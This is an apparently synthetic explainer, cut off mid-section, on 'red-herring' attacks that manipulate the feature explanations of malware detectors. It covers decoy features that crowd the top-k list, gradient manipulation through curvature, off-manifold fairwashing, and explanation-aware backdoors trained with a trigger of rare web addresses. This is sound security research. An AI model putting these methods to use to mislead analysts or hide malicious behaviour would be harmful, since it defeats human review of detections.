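# Red-herring attacks on malware classifiers: misleading the explanation of a detection

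## What is a red-herring attack on a malware detector?

A red-herring attack on a malware detector is an attempt to mislead the people who read the detector's explanations. Many machine-learning detectors classify a file as malware or benign and give a ranked list of the features that contributed most to that verdict. The attacker steers the list towards features unrelated to the harm the file does. In one form of the attack, the detector still calls the file malware, but the listed reasons are wrong. In another, the detector wrongly calls the file benign, and the listed reasons look harmless. The subject grew out of research on evading malware detectors and on the reliability of explanations for neural networks. Its name comes from a 2022 paper.

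### One alert and its ten features

Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, printed the explanations for three Android apps. One of the three belonged to SmsWatcher, a malware family that works with text messages. Their detector gave it a score of +0.99, where zero or more means malware, and these ten features weighed most:

| Feature | What it is | Relevance | Share of benign apps with it | Share of malware with it |
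|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS (requested) | permission to send texts | +10.94% | 3.19% | 53.89% |
| SMSActivity | name of a screen in the app | +9.72% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| SMSForwarder | name of a component | +9.72% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| SettingsActivity | name of a screen in the app | +9.72% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| SMS_RECEIVED | the app reacts when a text arrives | +8.13% | 1.09% | 20.08% |
| LAUNCHER | marks what starts when the user opens the app | −6.26% | 96.42% | 93.56% |
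| RECEIVE_SMS | permission to receive texts | −4.82% | 2.43% | 38.36% |
| SEND_SMS (used) | the code makes use of that permission | +3.83% | 3.11% | 44.76% |
| HttpPost | call that sends data to a web server | +3.52% | 29.95% | 51.89% |
| createFromPdu | call that decodes an incoming text | −3.51% | 1.44% | 16.19% |

Features with positive numbers pushed the score towards malware, and those with negative numbers pushed it towards benign. Each number is the feature's share of the total relevance, ignoring signs. These ten features account for about 70 percent of the total, and the analyst does not see the features that make up the rest. Someone who knows Android can guess within a minute what this app does, because it catches incoming texts, can send texts, has a component named SMSForwarder, and can post data to a server. The three component names hardly occur anywhere else, and Melis and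 colleagues call them a signature of the family.

In one row of the table, permission to receive texts counts in the app's favour, even though far more malware than benign software asks for it. A likely reason is that several features in the table tend to occur together, and a detector that learns all its weights at once can give one of them too much weight and compensate by lowering the weight of another. The number reflects how this detector used the feature, not how suspicious the feature is in itself.

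Analysts use lists like this one for triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to dismiss, investigate or escalate. They have little time for each alert because there are so many. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, cite an AV-Test Institute estimate of more than 360,000 new malware samples a day. Analysts therefore read only the first k entries, known as the top-k list. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, set k at 10 because they assumed that a malware analyst can easily examine that many features for one Android app. An attacker who controls the first ten entries therefore controls nearly everything a hurried analyst will see.

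### What the detector takes as input

The features in the table come from DREBIN, an Android malware detector designed to run on a phone (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014, *Drebin*). DREBIN collects strings from an app's disassembled code and its manifest, a file in which every Android app declares its parts and permissions, without running the app. The manifest yields four sets of strings: hardware the app asks for, permissions it requests, names of its components, and the system messages ("intents") it listens for. The code yields another four: calls to functions that a permission protects, permissions the code uses, calls that are common in malware, and network addresses. SEND_SMS therefore appears twice in the table, once as a permission requested and once as a permission used.

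In the study by Arp and colleagues the eight sets held roughly 545,000 different strings. An app becomes a vector of that length, with a 1 for each string it contains and a 0 everywhere else. A linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes, learns one weight $w_s$ for each string $s$. The score is then a plain sum over the strings present in the app:

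$$f(x)=\sum_{s\in x} w_s$$

DREBIN labels an application as malware if its score exceeds a set threshold. On 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, it caught 94 percent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The explanation takes almost no extra computation. While adding up the weights, DREBIN keeps the k largest ones on the malicious side, then inserts the matching features into sentence templates, so a user might read "App uses hardware feature camera." The data are old, but researchers who study explanations of malware detectors still return to DREBIN, partly because its features have readable names.

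Arp and colleagues concede that this kind of static analysis, which reads an app without running it, cannot rule out code that the app hides or loads later. More important for red herrings, it also counts a string in full even if the code around it never runs. Melis and colleagues point out that dead code, which does nothing, is fairly easy to add to an app. A feature can therefore carry weight in the score without having any part in what the app does. A decoy feature is one that an attacker wants in the top-k list for that reason.

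DREBIN depends on people to decide which strings to collect. Raff, Barker and colleagues removed that step in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). Their neural network, MalConv, takes the raw bytes of a Windows program as a sequence of over two million steps. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), MalConv reads up to 2 MB, fills shorter files with a padding symbol and truncates longer ones.

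A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points out that bytes are categories with no natural distance between them. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for instance, 116 and 117 can stand for two jump instructions with opposite conditions. MalConv therefore replaces each byte with an embedding, a set of eight learned numbers, so that bytes with similar roles can lie close together. It applies 128 filters to successive windows of 500 bytes, keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and turns those 128 values into a probability. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) states that a file is classified as malware if this probability is 0.5 or more.

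Two megabytes make about 4,000 windows, but each filter keeps only one response, so at most 128 windows can reach the final layers. This is presumably what Raff and colleagues mean when they write that the design lets them identify interpretable regions of a program. These regions are harder to interpret than DREBIN's features, though. A DREBIN alert might show the analyst "permission to send texts", while a MalConv alert shows a range of byte positions, and the analyst has to open the file to find out whether it holds code, a picture or filler. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces later work on raw bytes from MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but byte-level explanations are still hard to read.

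### How attributions work

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature, or each byte, a number for its influence on the verdict. Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ be the input, $\theta$ the detector's parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ its score. An explanation method $h$ returns one relevance value per feature, $r=h(x;\theta)=(r_1,\dots,r_d)$. In DREBIN, these values are the detector's own weights. For a neural network, $h$ is usually a post-hoc explanation, which is calculated separately after the decision.

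The simplest choice is the gradient:

$$h(x;\theta)=\left|\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. Noppel and colleagues note that this sensitivity to infinitely small changes is, strictly speaking, not a measure of relevance. The mismatch is clear for DREBIN's inputs, because an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Melis and colleagues found a more practical problem. An app contains only a small fraction of all known strings, and the plain gradient tends to give the analyst a list with many features the app does not have at the top.

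Multiplying by the input, feature by feature, removes them:

$$h(x;\theta)=\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x}\odot x$$

Every absent feature now gets zero. For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights, so the product is $w_i x_i$. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) writes DREBIN's explanation this way, and *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) also notes that the relevance values DREBIN reports are exactly its weights. Melis and colleagues divided these products by the sum of their absolute values to get the percentages in the table above.

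They also explained a random forest, a detector that takes a vote among many decision trees and has no usable gradient. To do this, they trained a smooth stand-in on the forest's outputs and explained the stand-in, which matched the forest on more than 99 percent of test apps on average. The forest classified the same SmsWatcher app as benign. SEND_SMS still headed its list, but the forest did not treat the app's own text-message components as suspicious. An attribution therefore depends on both the file and the detector, so the same file can have different explanations under different detectors without any tampering.

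Gradients fail in another way when a score saturates. Take a toy detector with two features and the score $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, and a file that has both features. The score is 1 and small changes do not move it, so the gradient is zero and both features get no credit, although without them the score would be 0. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from an anchor point $x'$, often an empty input, to the real one:

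$$h(x;\theta)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_\theta\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}\,dt$$

From the anchor $(0,0)$, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature gets one half, and the two halves add up to the whole change in the score. But the result depends on which anchor someone chooses, even when the detector and the file stay the same. With the anchor $(0,1)$, both features get zero again because the score doesn't change along that path.

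A byte-based detector treats each byte as a label, and a derivative with respect to a label is undefined. The software instead takes derivatives with respect to the eight embedding numbers for each byte, then combines them into a single value.

Three other explanation methods are common in malware research. Relevance propagation, one of them, passes the detector's output back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and the total stays the same in every layer until it reaches the input features.

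LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs each through the detector. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this model are the attribution.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, with features as the players. Each feature's credit is the average change in the score when that feature is added to the ones before it, over all possible orders. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large inputs, so SHAP estimates it from samples and fills in absent features with values from a set of background files.

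In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) class LIME and SHAP as model-agnostic because both need only the detector's outputs. Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation need its internals. This difference affects what an attacker can exploit, because LIME and SHAP depend on how the detector behaves on artificial inputs, while gradients depend on how steeply its output changes at or near the real input.

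### The attack in formal terms

The attacker first chooses a target explanation $\tilde r$, the attribution they want the analyst to see. With input manipulation, the attacker replaces the file $x$ with a modified file $\tilde x$ that does the same harm, so that $h(\tilde x;\theta)\approx\tilde r$. The detector doesn't change, and each file needs its own modifications. With model manipulation, the attacker replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\tilde\theta$, so that $h(x;\tilde\theta)\approx\tilde r$ for a whole class of files. A common method is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the attacker trains into the model and that a particular input pattern, the trigger, activates. Without the trigger, the model's verdicts and explanations stay the same or nearly the same.

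Since analysts read the top of the list, researchers often compare explanations by their intersection size, the share of features that two top-k lists have in common:

$$IS(r_0,r_1)=\frac{|\,\mathrm{Top}_k(r_0)\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(r_1)\,|}{k}$$

If $k=10$ and the lists before and after an attack share three features, the intersection size is 0.3. If this had happened to the SmsWatcher alert, the score could still be +0.99 and the label still malware, but seven of the ten rows might concern an advertising library and a weather service. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the app was a nuisance that showed too many adverts.

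The explanation an attacker forces does not have to be a coherent false account. In experiments on images, Noppel and colleagues also forced two other kinds. One was a meaningless pattern, meant to suggest that the explanation tool had failed so that the analyst would set the sample aside. The other was an inverted explanation, which ranked the least relevant parts of the image highest. They concede that an inverted explanation is rather obvious in a picture. They argue that it might go unnoticed in fields where the analyst can review only the ten most relevant features, and triage of Android apps is such a field.

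### One name for two attacks

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) introduced the term "red herring" to this literature in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, with a narrower meaning than the everyday one. Their preprint described three attacks that work through a backdoor. "Fooling explanations" changes the explanation but not the verdict. A "red-herring" attack changes the explanation and flips the verdict, in the case relevant here from malware to benign. "Full disguise" flips the verdict but keeps the original explanation. They called the whole family "blinding attacks" in the preprint and renamed it "explanation-aware backdoors" in the 2023 version, but kept the names of the three attacks.

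Under that strict usage, an attack is not a red herring if the detector still labels the file malware. But both versions of the paper say in the introduction that forcing a false explanation can mislead an analyst on its own. The 2023 appendix describes misleading an analyst about a malware sample, and only then adds that the situation becomes critical if the sample also evades the detector. The broad sense of "red-herring attack" covers misleading explanations whether or not the file evades detection.

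Other authors use different terms. Mia and Pritom call an attack that changes the explanation but keeps the prediction an I-attack (for "interpreter"), and one that changes both a CI-attack (for "classifier and interpreter"). "Verdict-preserving" and "verdict-flipping" express the same distinction. Neither code covers full disguise, which changes the prediction but keeps the explanation. Noppel and colleagues consider full disguise practically useless against malware detectors, because a file labelled benign on the basis of malicious features would attract the attention the attacker wanted to avoid.

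An attacker has more reason to use the verdict-preserving form when they cannot flip the verdict, or when several detectors examine the file and one of them is bound to flag it. The explanation may then be the only thing left to influence. Mia and Pritom worry about this case in particular, in which the detector is right and a false explanation persuades the analyst to overrule it. An attacker with enough control over the model to suppress the alert would surely prefer to do that, and Noppel and colleagues observe that an adversary who can install a backdoor for explanations can equally attack the prediction. Whatever the attacker's motives, defenders have reason to care about verdict-preserving attacks, because these do not change the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, and so people cannot discover them from the figures they usually use to judge a detector.

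### Who controls what

How much an attacker can do depends on whether they have access to the file, the model, or the explainer, which is the software that computes the attribution.

| The attacker controls | Verdict stays "malware" | Verdict flips to "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| the file | The detector flags the altered file, and the list shows decoy features. An I-attack by input manipulation. | The altered file passes as benign, and the list gives harmless reasons. A CI-attack by input manipulation. |
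| the model | The changed model flags the file and gives false reasons, for every file or only for files with the trigger. "Fooling explanations" in Noppel and colleagues' terms. | The trigger changes the verdict and the reasons together. "Red herring" in Noppel and colleagues' terms. |
| the explainer | The detector is untouched, but altered settings or background files produce a false list. | Impossible by this route alone, because the explainer runs after the decision. |

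Mia and Pritom give an example of who holds each of these positions. A model developer knows everything about the model and can adjust its parameters. An auditor knows less but may control the settings of the explanation method, or may wrap the model in another model to explain it. An ordinary user can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A malware author is normally in the same position as an ordinary user, with full control over the file but nothing else.

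According to Noppel and colleagues, a criminal could gain control over the model through outsourced training, by poisoning the training data, or by replacing the whole model during a break-in. Their own experiments, which include an attack that flips the verdict of a detector using DREBIN's features, assume that the attacker controls the training.

The attack in the file row needs the least access, but the altered program has to keep working, a constraint that research on images does not have. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly as long as the change stays invisible. Malware changes don't have to be invisible, but Noppel and colleagues note that some of DREBIN's features cannot change without damaging what the malware does. This rules out many of the inputs $\tilde x$ that the mathematics would otherwise allow.

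### Two things that are easy to confuse with it

Attackers can also use explanations to evade a detector, without trying to mislead anyone who reads them. Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, trained a transformer to recognise Windows malware from the function calls in a program. They then used integrated gradients to find which calls contributed most to a malware verdict, and altered those calls until the detector missed the sample. Their larger dataset held 94,123 malicious and 54,154 benign files, and they report that the method reliably caused misclassification even where the detector had been highly accurate. In 2018, Melis and colleagues had already found that their detectors concentrated relevance on very few features, and warned that such detectors are easier to evade.

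In explanation-guided evasion, the attacker reads an attribution that is accurate enough to use, whereas a red-herring attack gives the analyst a misleading one. A red herring that flips the verdict is also an evasion, but ordinary evasion doesn't aim for a particular explanation, so whatever the explainer shows afterwards is a by-product.

The other confusion is only over the name. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) studies text classifiers, such as hate speech filters, that are paired with a second model that detects deliberate tampering. The attack adds words to a text so that the second model reports tampering, while the classifier still labels the text correctly and its meaning stays the same to a human reader. A moderator who checks such a case sees a correct label and an apparently pointless alarm, and after enough of these may stop trusting the alarms. Rusert tested the attack on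 four datasets against three tampering detectors. Averaged over the classifiers for each dataset, the detectors lost between 20 and 71 points of accuracy, while the classifiers' accuracy held steady or rose, by about 13 points at most. A simple check on the classifier's confidence, which needs no retraining, restored much of the lost accuracy.

Rusert's attack partly resembles a verdict-preserving attack on a malware detector, since in both the main classifier is right and the real target is the person working with it. But Rusert's attack does not use attributions. The moderator sees a false yes-or-no alarm from a separate model rather than a ranked list of reasons.

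## How can the explanation change while the verdict stays the same?

An attacker can change a detector's gradient explanation without changing its verdict, even though both come from the same function. The verdict depends only on whether a single number, the score, falls above or below a threshold. The attribution has one number for every feature, which for DREBIN means about 545,000. Holding the score fixed puts only one condition on the input, so the input can still vary in many other ways, some of which alter the attribution.

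### The attacker's problem

With input manipulation, the attacker looks for a changed file $\tilde x$ whose attribution comes as close as possible to the target explanation $\tilde r$:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \big\|h(\tilde x;\theta)-\tilde r\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(\tilde x)>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad c(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the score above which the detector labels a file as malware, $c$ measures how much the file has changed, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. In research on images, $c$ is the distance between the original and altered images. For malware, the limit comes mainly from the need to keep the program working. An attacker who cares only about the top-k list has an easier problem, because the decoy features only have to outrank the others, and their exact values don't matter.

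Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, solved a version of this problem for image classifiers. They asked for a nearly constant output, an explanation close to the target, and a change too small to see. To get there, they adjusted the picture step by step to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal L(\tilde x)=\big\|h(\tilde x;\theta)-\tilde r\big\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|f_\theta(\tilde x)-f_\theta(x)\big\|^2$$

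The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second holds the output in place, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

To steer a gradient, the attacker needs to know how it changes, which means taking a second derivative. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. Dombrowski and colleagues got around this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that follows the same shape. They ran the search on the smoothed network, then tested the result on the original one.

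This manipulation was tested on 100 random images for each of six explanation methods. For example, a picture of a dog was given the explanation for a picture of a cat. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Three other network designs gave similar results.

Other attacks don't aim for a particular explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first published attack on explanations. That attack repeatedly adjusts the input in whatever direction changes the explanation most, as long as the predicted class stays the same and no pixel's value changes by more than a set amount.

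These attacks also differ in how much of the output they preserve. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the whole output nearly constant, while Ghorbani and colleagues keep only the class. A verdict-preserving attack on malware needs only the looser condition, $f_\theta(\tilde x)>\tau$. The simplest attack depends on this condition because it lets the score rise by any amount.

### Crowding out the list

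As an illustration, take a linear detector with a bias of −2, which calls a file malware if the score is above 0. A file has three harmful features with weights 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so its score is

$$-2+2.0+1.5+1.0=2.5$$

The attacker adds three decoy features unrelated to the harm, with weights 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1. They raise the score by 6.8, from 2.5 to 9.3, and the verdict is still malware.

| Feature | Weight | Rank before | Rank after |
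|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy A | 2.5 | absent | 1 |
| Decoy B | 2.2 | absent | 2 |
| Decoy C | 2.1 | absent | 3 |
| Harmful A | 2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful B | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmful C | 1.0 | 3 | 6 |

An analyst who reads the top three entries now sees only decoys, so the intersection size is 0. The harmful features have the same weights as before but rank lower, and an analyst who reads six entries would find them all. To push every harmful feature out of a list of length k, the attacker needs k decoys that each weigh more than the heaviest harmful feature, so a top-10 list is harder to fill than a top-3 list.

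An evader could not use these decoys, because evasion requires bringing the score down from 2.5 to 0 or below and every decoy in the table raises it. An attacker who accepts detection can add any feature that raises the score. This produces a higher-confidence alert, and a team that sorts its queue by score might look at this file sooner. The attacker can avoid raising the score if the list ranks features by size and ignores the sign, as the SmsWatcher table did. Two decoys with weights +2.4 and −2.4 cancel each other, leave the score at 2.5, and still take two of the top three places.

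The attack works only if some features have large weights and look innocent. This is a real restriction, because there is usually a reason for a detector's large weights, and an analyst who sees three alarming permissions will stay suspicious. But the SmsWatcher table already contained a candidate in SettingsActivity, a name that could belong to almost any app, which had exactly the same relevance as SMSForwarder. A detector that learns from hundreds of thousands of strings can easily give large weights to some that mean very little.

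The nearest published parallel is an attack on image classifiers, described in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025). The attack starts with a picture and finds the class that the network ranks second for it. It then takes another picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, picks out its most relevant pixel values, and blends them into the original at strengths from 3 to 15 percent. The attack takes a single step and needs only the network's predictions and explanations, not its internals. At equal strength, it changed the explanations much more than random noise did, especially for a transformer.

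However, the pixels that EXIAA borrows support a rival class. In a two-class detector the rival is "benign", so copying the method directly would lower the malware score, and the attack would have to stop before the score crossed the threshold. Crowding out instead borrows features that support the file's existing verdict. Pesce and colleagues also measured the total change in the explanation, which can be large even if the top-ranked features stay much the same.

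### Turning the gradient

A linear detector gives each feature the same weight in every file, but in a neural network a feature's influence depends on the rest of the input. The attacker therefore has a second way to change the list of features in the explanation.

Suppose the score is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$. At the point $(1,0)$ the score is 1 and the gradient is $(2,0)$, so the explanation highlights only the first feature. At $(0,1)$ the score is still 1, but the gradient is $(0,2)$, so the explanation highlights only the second. The attacker can move from one point to the other along the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$, where the score is always 1. The gradient rotates by 90 degrees along the way because it is always perpendicular to the curve of equal score, and this curve bends.

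Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere. They divide the gradient by its length, $n=\nabla f/\|\nabla f\|$, which leaves the ranking of the features alone. For a network with softplus units, and in a region where the gradient does not shrink to zero, they prove that

$$\|n(x)-n(\tilde x)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\;d(x,\tilde x)\ \le\ \beta\,C\;d(x,\tilde x)$$

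$\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $x$, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus units bend. On the circle above, the curvature is 1 and the path has length $\pi/2$, so the bound is about 1.57. The actual change, from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

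If the score is multiplied by 10,000, so that $f=10{,}000\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, the points with score 1 form a circle of radius 0.01 and curvature 100. The same quarter turn now takes a path of length 0.016. The bound multiplies curvature by distance, so a surface that bends a hundred times as sharply allows the same turn with a hundredth of the movement. An attacker may therefore need only a tiny change to redirect the explanation of a sharply curved network.

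ReLU networks are an extreme case. Their surfaces of equal score consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the gradient changes direction abruptly. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network. Smoothing the kinks may therefore serve as a defence.

The theorem shows that low curvature keeps explanations steady, but a loose bound does not prove that an attack exists, because the surface could be sharply curved only in directions that are no use to the attacker. The claim in the 2019 paper's title, that geometry is to blame, therefore depends as much on the experiments as on the theorem.

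The 2019 bound covers only moves that leave the score exactly where it was. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a simpler bound that also allows the score to drift a little:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(\tilde x)\|\ \le\ H^{*}\,L$$

$L$ is the length of any path from $x$ to $\tilde x$. $H^{*}$ is an upper bound on the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each feature changes.

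A second illustration shows how misleading a gradient can become. Take the score

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

The second feature adds a ripple of at most 0.01 to the score in either direction. At $x_2=0.00157$, the top of a ripple, the gradient is $(1,0)$, and the explanation correctly ranks the first feature highest. The attacker then moves $x_2$ to 0. The score changes by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes $(1,10)$, so a feature with almost no effect now ranks first, with ten times the relevance of the feature that determines the score. The ceiling $H^{*}$ is 10,000 here, so the bound on the gradient's change is about 15.7, and the actual change is 10.

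This trick would not work on integrated gradients, because the ripple's contribution over a whole path can't exceed 0.01. But in their image experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues also made integrated gradients produce target explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a bound for integrated gradients in a single-layer network. This bound also grows with curvature and the size of the weights, as well as with the distance from the anchor.

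The top-k list also depends on the gap between neighbouring entries. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to widen these gaps directly, without trying to reduce curvature. This could help because, to swap two features with gradients $a>b$, the attacker has to change the gradient by at least $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. For $(2,0)$ that is 1.41, and for $(2.0,\,1.9)$ it is 0.07, a twentieth as much. The last two entries of the SmsWatcher list had relevances of 3.52 and 3.51 percent, so their order carried hardly any information.

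Recent experiments support the link between curvature and fragile gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for the small change to each image that turned its gradient explanation furthest, while penalising changes in the output. They scored the turn on a scale from 0 to about 2, where lower means steadier. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, averaged 0.61, a turn of about 35 degrees. Training with an explicit penalty that lowers curvature reduced the average to 0.11, and training with a larger learning rate, which also favours flatter networks, reduced it to 0.10, or about 6 degrees. Accuracy rose in both cases. Scores varied widely between images, and a vision transformer had much less room to improve, going from 0.11 to between 0.07 and 0.08.

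A network can get very good scores for stable explanations even after it has stopped working. In one comparison, replacing the units with smoother ones after training gave ResNet-50 a perfect 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than chance.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the curvature argument does not apply to explanations made from attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. Flatter training often failed to stabilize these explanations, and they attribute the difference to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Several newer malware detectors are transformers, so a result proved for gradients is weak evidence about explanations that display their attention.

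For a linear detector such as DREBIN, all second derivatives are zero, so the gradient cannot change, as both curvature bounds imply. Crowding out still works because the list shows each weight multiplied by the presence of the feature, and the attacker changes which features are present. Reducing a detector's curvature therefore does nothing to prevent crowding out. The small-move argument also fits pixels much better than permissions, because a DREBIN feature is either present or absent and cannot change in steps of 0.016.

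### Freedom off the data

An attacker who controls the model instead of the file can exploit another kind of freedom, because training data determine a detector's behavior only on files like those it was trained on.

Suppose two features always occur together in real files. One detector scores a file as $2x_1-1$ and another scores it as $2x_2-1$, and a positive score means malware.

| File | $2x_1-1$ | $2x_2-1$ |
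|---|---|---|
| neither feature | −1 | −1 |
| both features | +1 | +1 |
| only the first (never occurs) | +1 | −1 |
| only the second (never occurs) | −1 | +1 |

The two detectors give the same verdict on every real file. Their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the explanation points to the first feature for one detector and the second feature for the other. If the first feature is a component called SMSForwarder and the second is a harmless settings screen, someone who replaces the first detector with the second shifts every explanation from SMSForwarder to the settings screen without changing any verdict.

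The three component names in the SmsWatcher table may be an example of this. All three had the same frequencies in the data and the same relevance, 9.72 percent. Equal relevance is expected if they always occur in the same apps, because a support vector machine works best when it splits weight equally among features that always occur together. In that case, someone able to edit the weights could move the combined 29 percent onto SettingsActivity without changing the score of any real app.

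*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) works out the general case. Its first example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. An explanation of the new model attributes almost everything to the two financial features and almost nothing to gender, although gender still matters as much as before.

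Realistic data often fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs. Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$. Training determines the model's slope along the surface but not in the $D-d$ directions that lead away from it, while a gradient explanation covers all $D$. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface and gives almost any chosen gradient explanation, with an average squared error of at most $d/D$ after suitable rescaling. The explanation can therefore be controlled more closely when $d$ is small relative to $D$.

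They also did this in practice, training image classifiers to match an original network's outputs while showing the number 42 as the explanation of every picture. The explanations scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, including on test images. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single tampered network produced misleading explanations under the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods at once.

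An accuracy test can't detect this, because its files come from the same thin region as the training data. The two detectors in the table agree on the score of every real file, so adding more real files to the test doesn't help. A tester would have to build artificial files with one feature and not the other, or compare the explanations with those of a trusted copy. An attacker who controls training can directly train the detector to change its explanation while keeping its verdict, as Noppel and colleagues do by adding the explanation to the quantity that training minimises.

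Some explanation methods use artificial files, so their results depend on how they fill in a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two versions of the Shapley value that agree only when the features are independent. One replaces the missing feature with a value from a reference set of files. The other uses the expected score given the remaining features.

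If half of all files have both features and half have neither, the two versions explain the detector $2x_1-1$ differently. For a file with both features, the replacement version gives the first a credit of 1 and the second a credit of 0, which matches the formula, since it uses only $x_1$. The expectation version gives each feature one half, because knowing either feature reveals the other and therefore the score. It gives the same credits for the second detector, $2x_2-1$.

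The expectation version therefore does not change when the attacker swaps one of these detectors for the other, but it credits a feature the detector never uses. The replacement version correctly reflects the formula but changes completely after the swap. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution involves such choices, and that which of two explanations is correct often depends on which properties one wants.

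### Faithful explanations can mislead too

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. One way to check this is to delete features and see how the score changes. In the crowded file, deleting the three decoys lowers the score from 9.3 to 2.5, while deleting the three harmful features lowers it only to 4.8. The decoys contributed more to the score and would have triggered the alert on their own. The list is therefore faithful, but the analyst can't learn from it what the file does.

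The rippled score fails the same check. Changing the first feature from 1 to 0 moves the score by 1, and no change to the second can move it by more than 0.02, but the gradient ranks the second feature highest. That explanation is unfaithful, even though the software computed the gradient correctly.

It is harder to say whether the explanation of the bank's model is faithful. It is faithful to the formula, because changing an applicant's taxes while holding income fixed changes the score a lot. But real applicants' taxes move with their income, so the two large terms cancel and gender affects the score far more than income or taxes do. The explanation is unfaithful to how the model treats real applicants, which is presumably what a regulator wants to know.

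Better explanation methods could help against the ripple, and perhaps against the bank, but not against crowding out, where the explanation is already accurate. The analyst's mistake there is to assume that the features that most influenced the detector must show what the app does.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes a scenario in which the model classifies the input correctly, but its explanation is wrong or differs from the one a human would give. This scenario covers both faithful and unfaithful lists. The analyst needs an independent idea of why the file is malware to notice the difference, and there is seldom time to form one during triage.

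## What happened when researchers tampered with an Android malware detector?

Noppel and colleagues retrained a detector that uses DREBIN's features so that it responded to a hidden trigger, a set of ten rare web addresses. When a malicious app contained the addresses, the detector labelled it benign, and its explanation listed ten harmless features that the researchers had chosen. On apps without the addresses, the detector performed about as well as before and gave mostly the same explanations. The researchers used only pictures to test the version of the attack that changes the explanation but keeps the verdict, and it worked less well there.

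### Training a detector to give false reasons

The attacker takes an ordinary, well-trained detector with parameters $\theta_{orig}$ and trains it a little further on a mixture of clean files and files with the trigger. Normal training would penalise only wrong verdicts. The attacker's training minimises this loss, summed over all the files:

$$\mathcal L(x,y;\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{CE}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\big)$$

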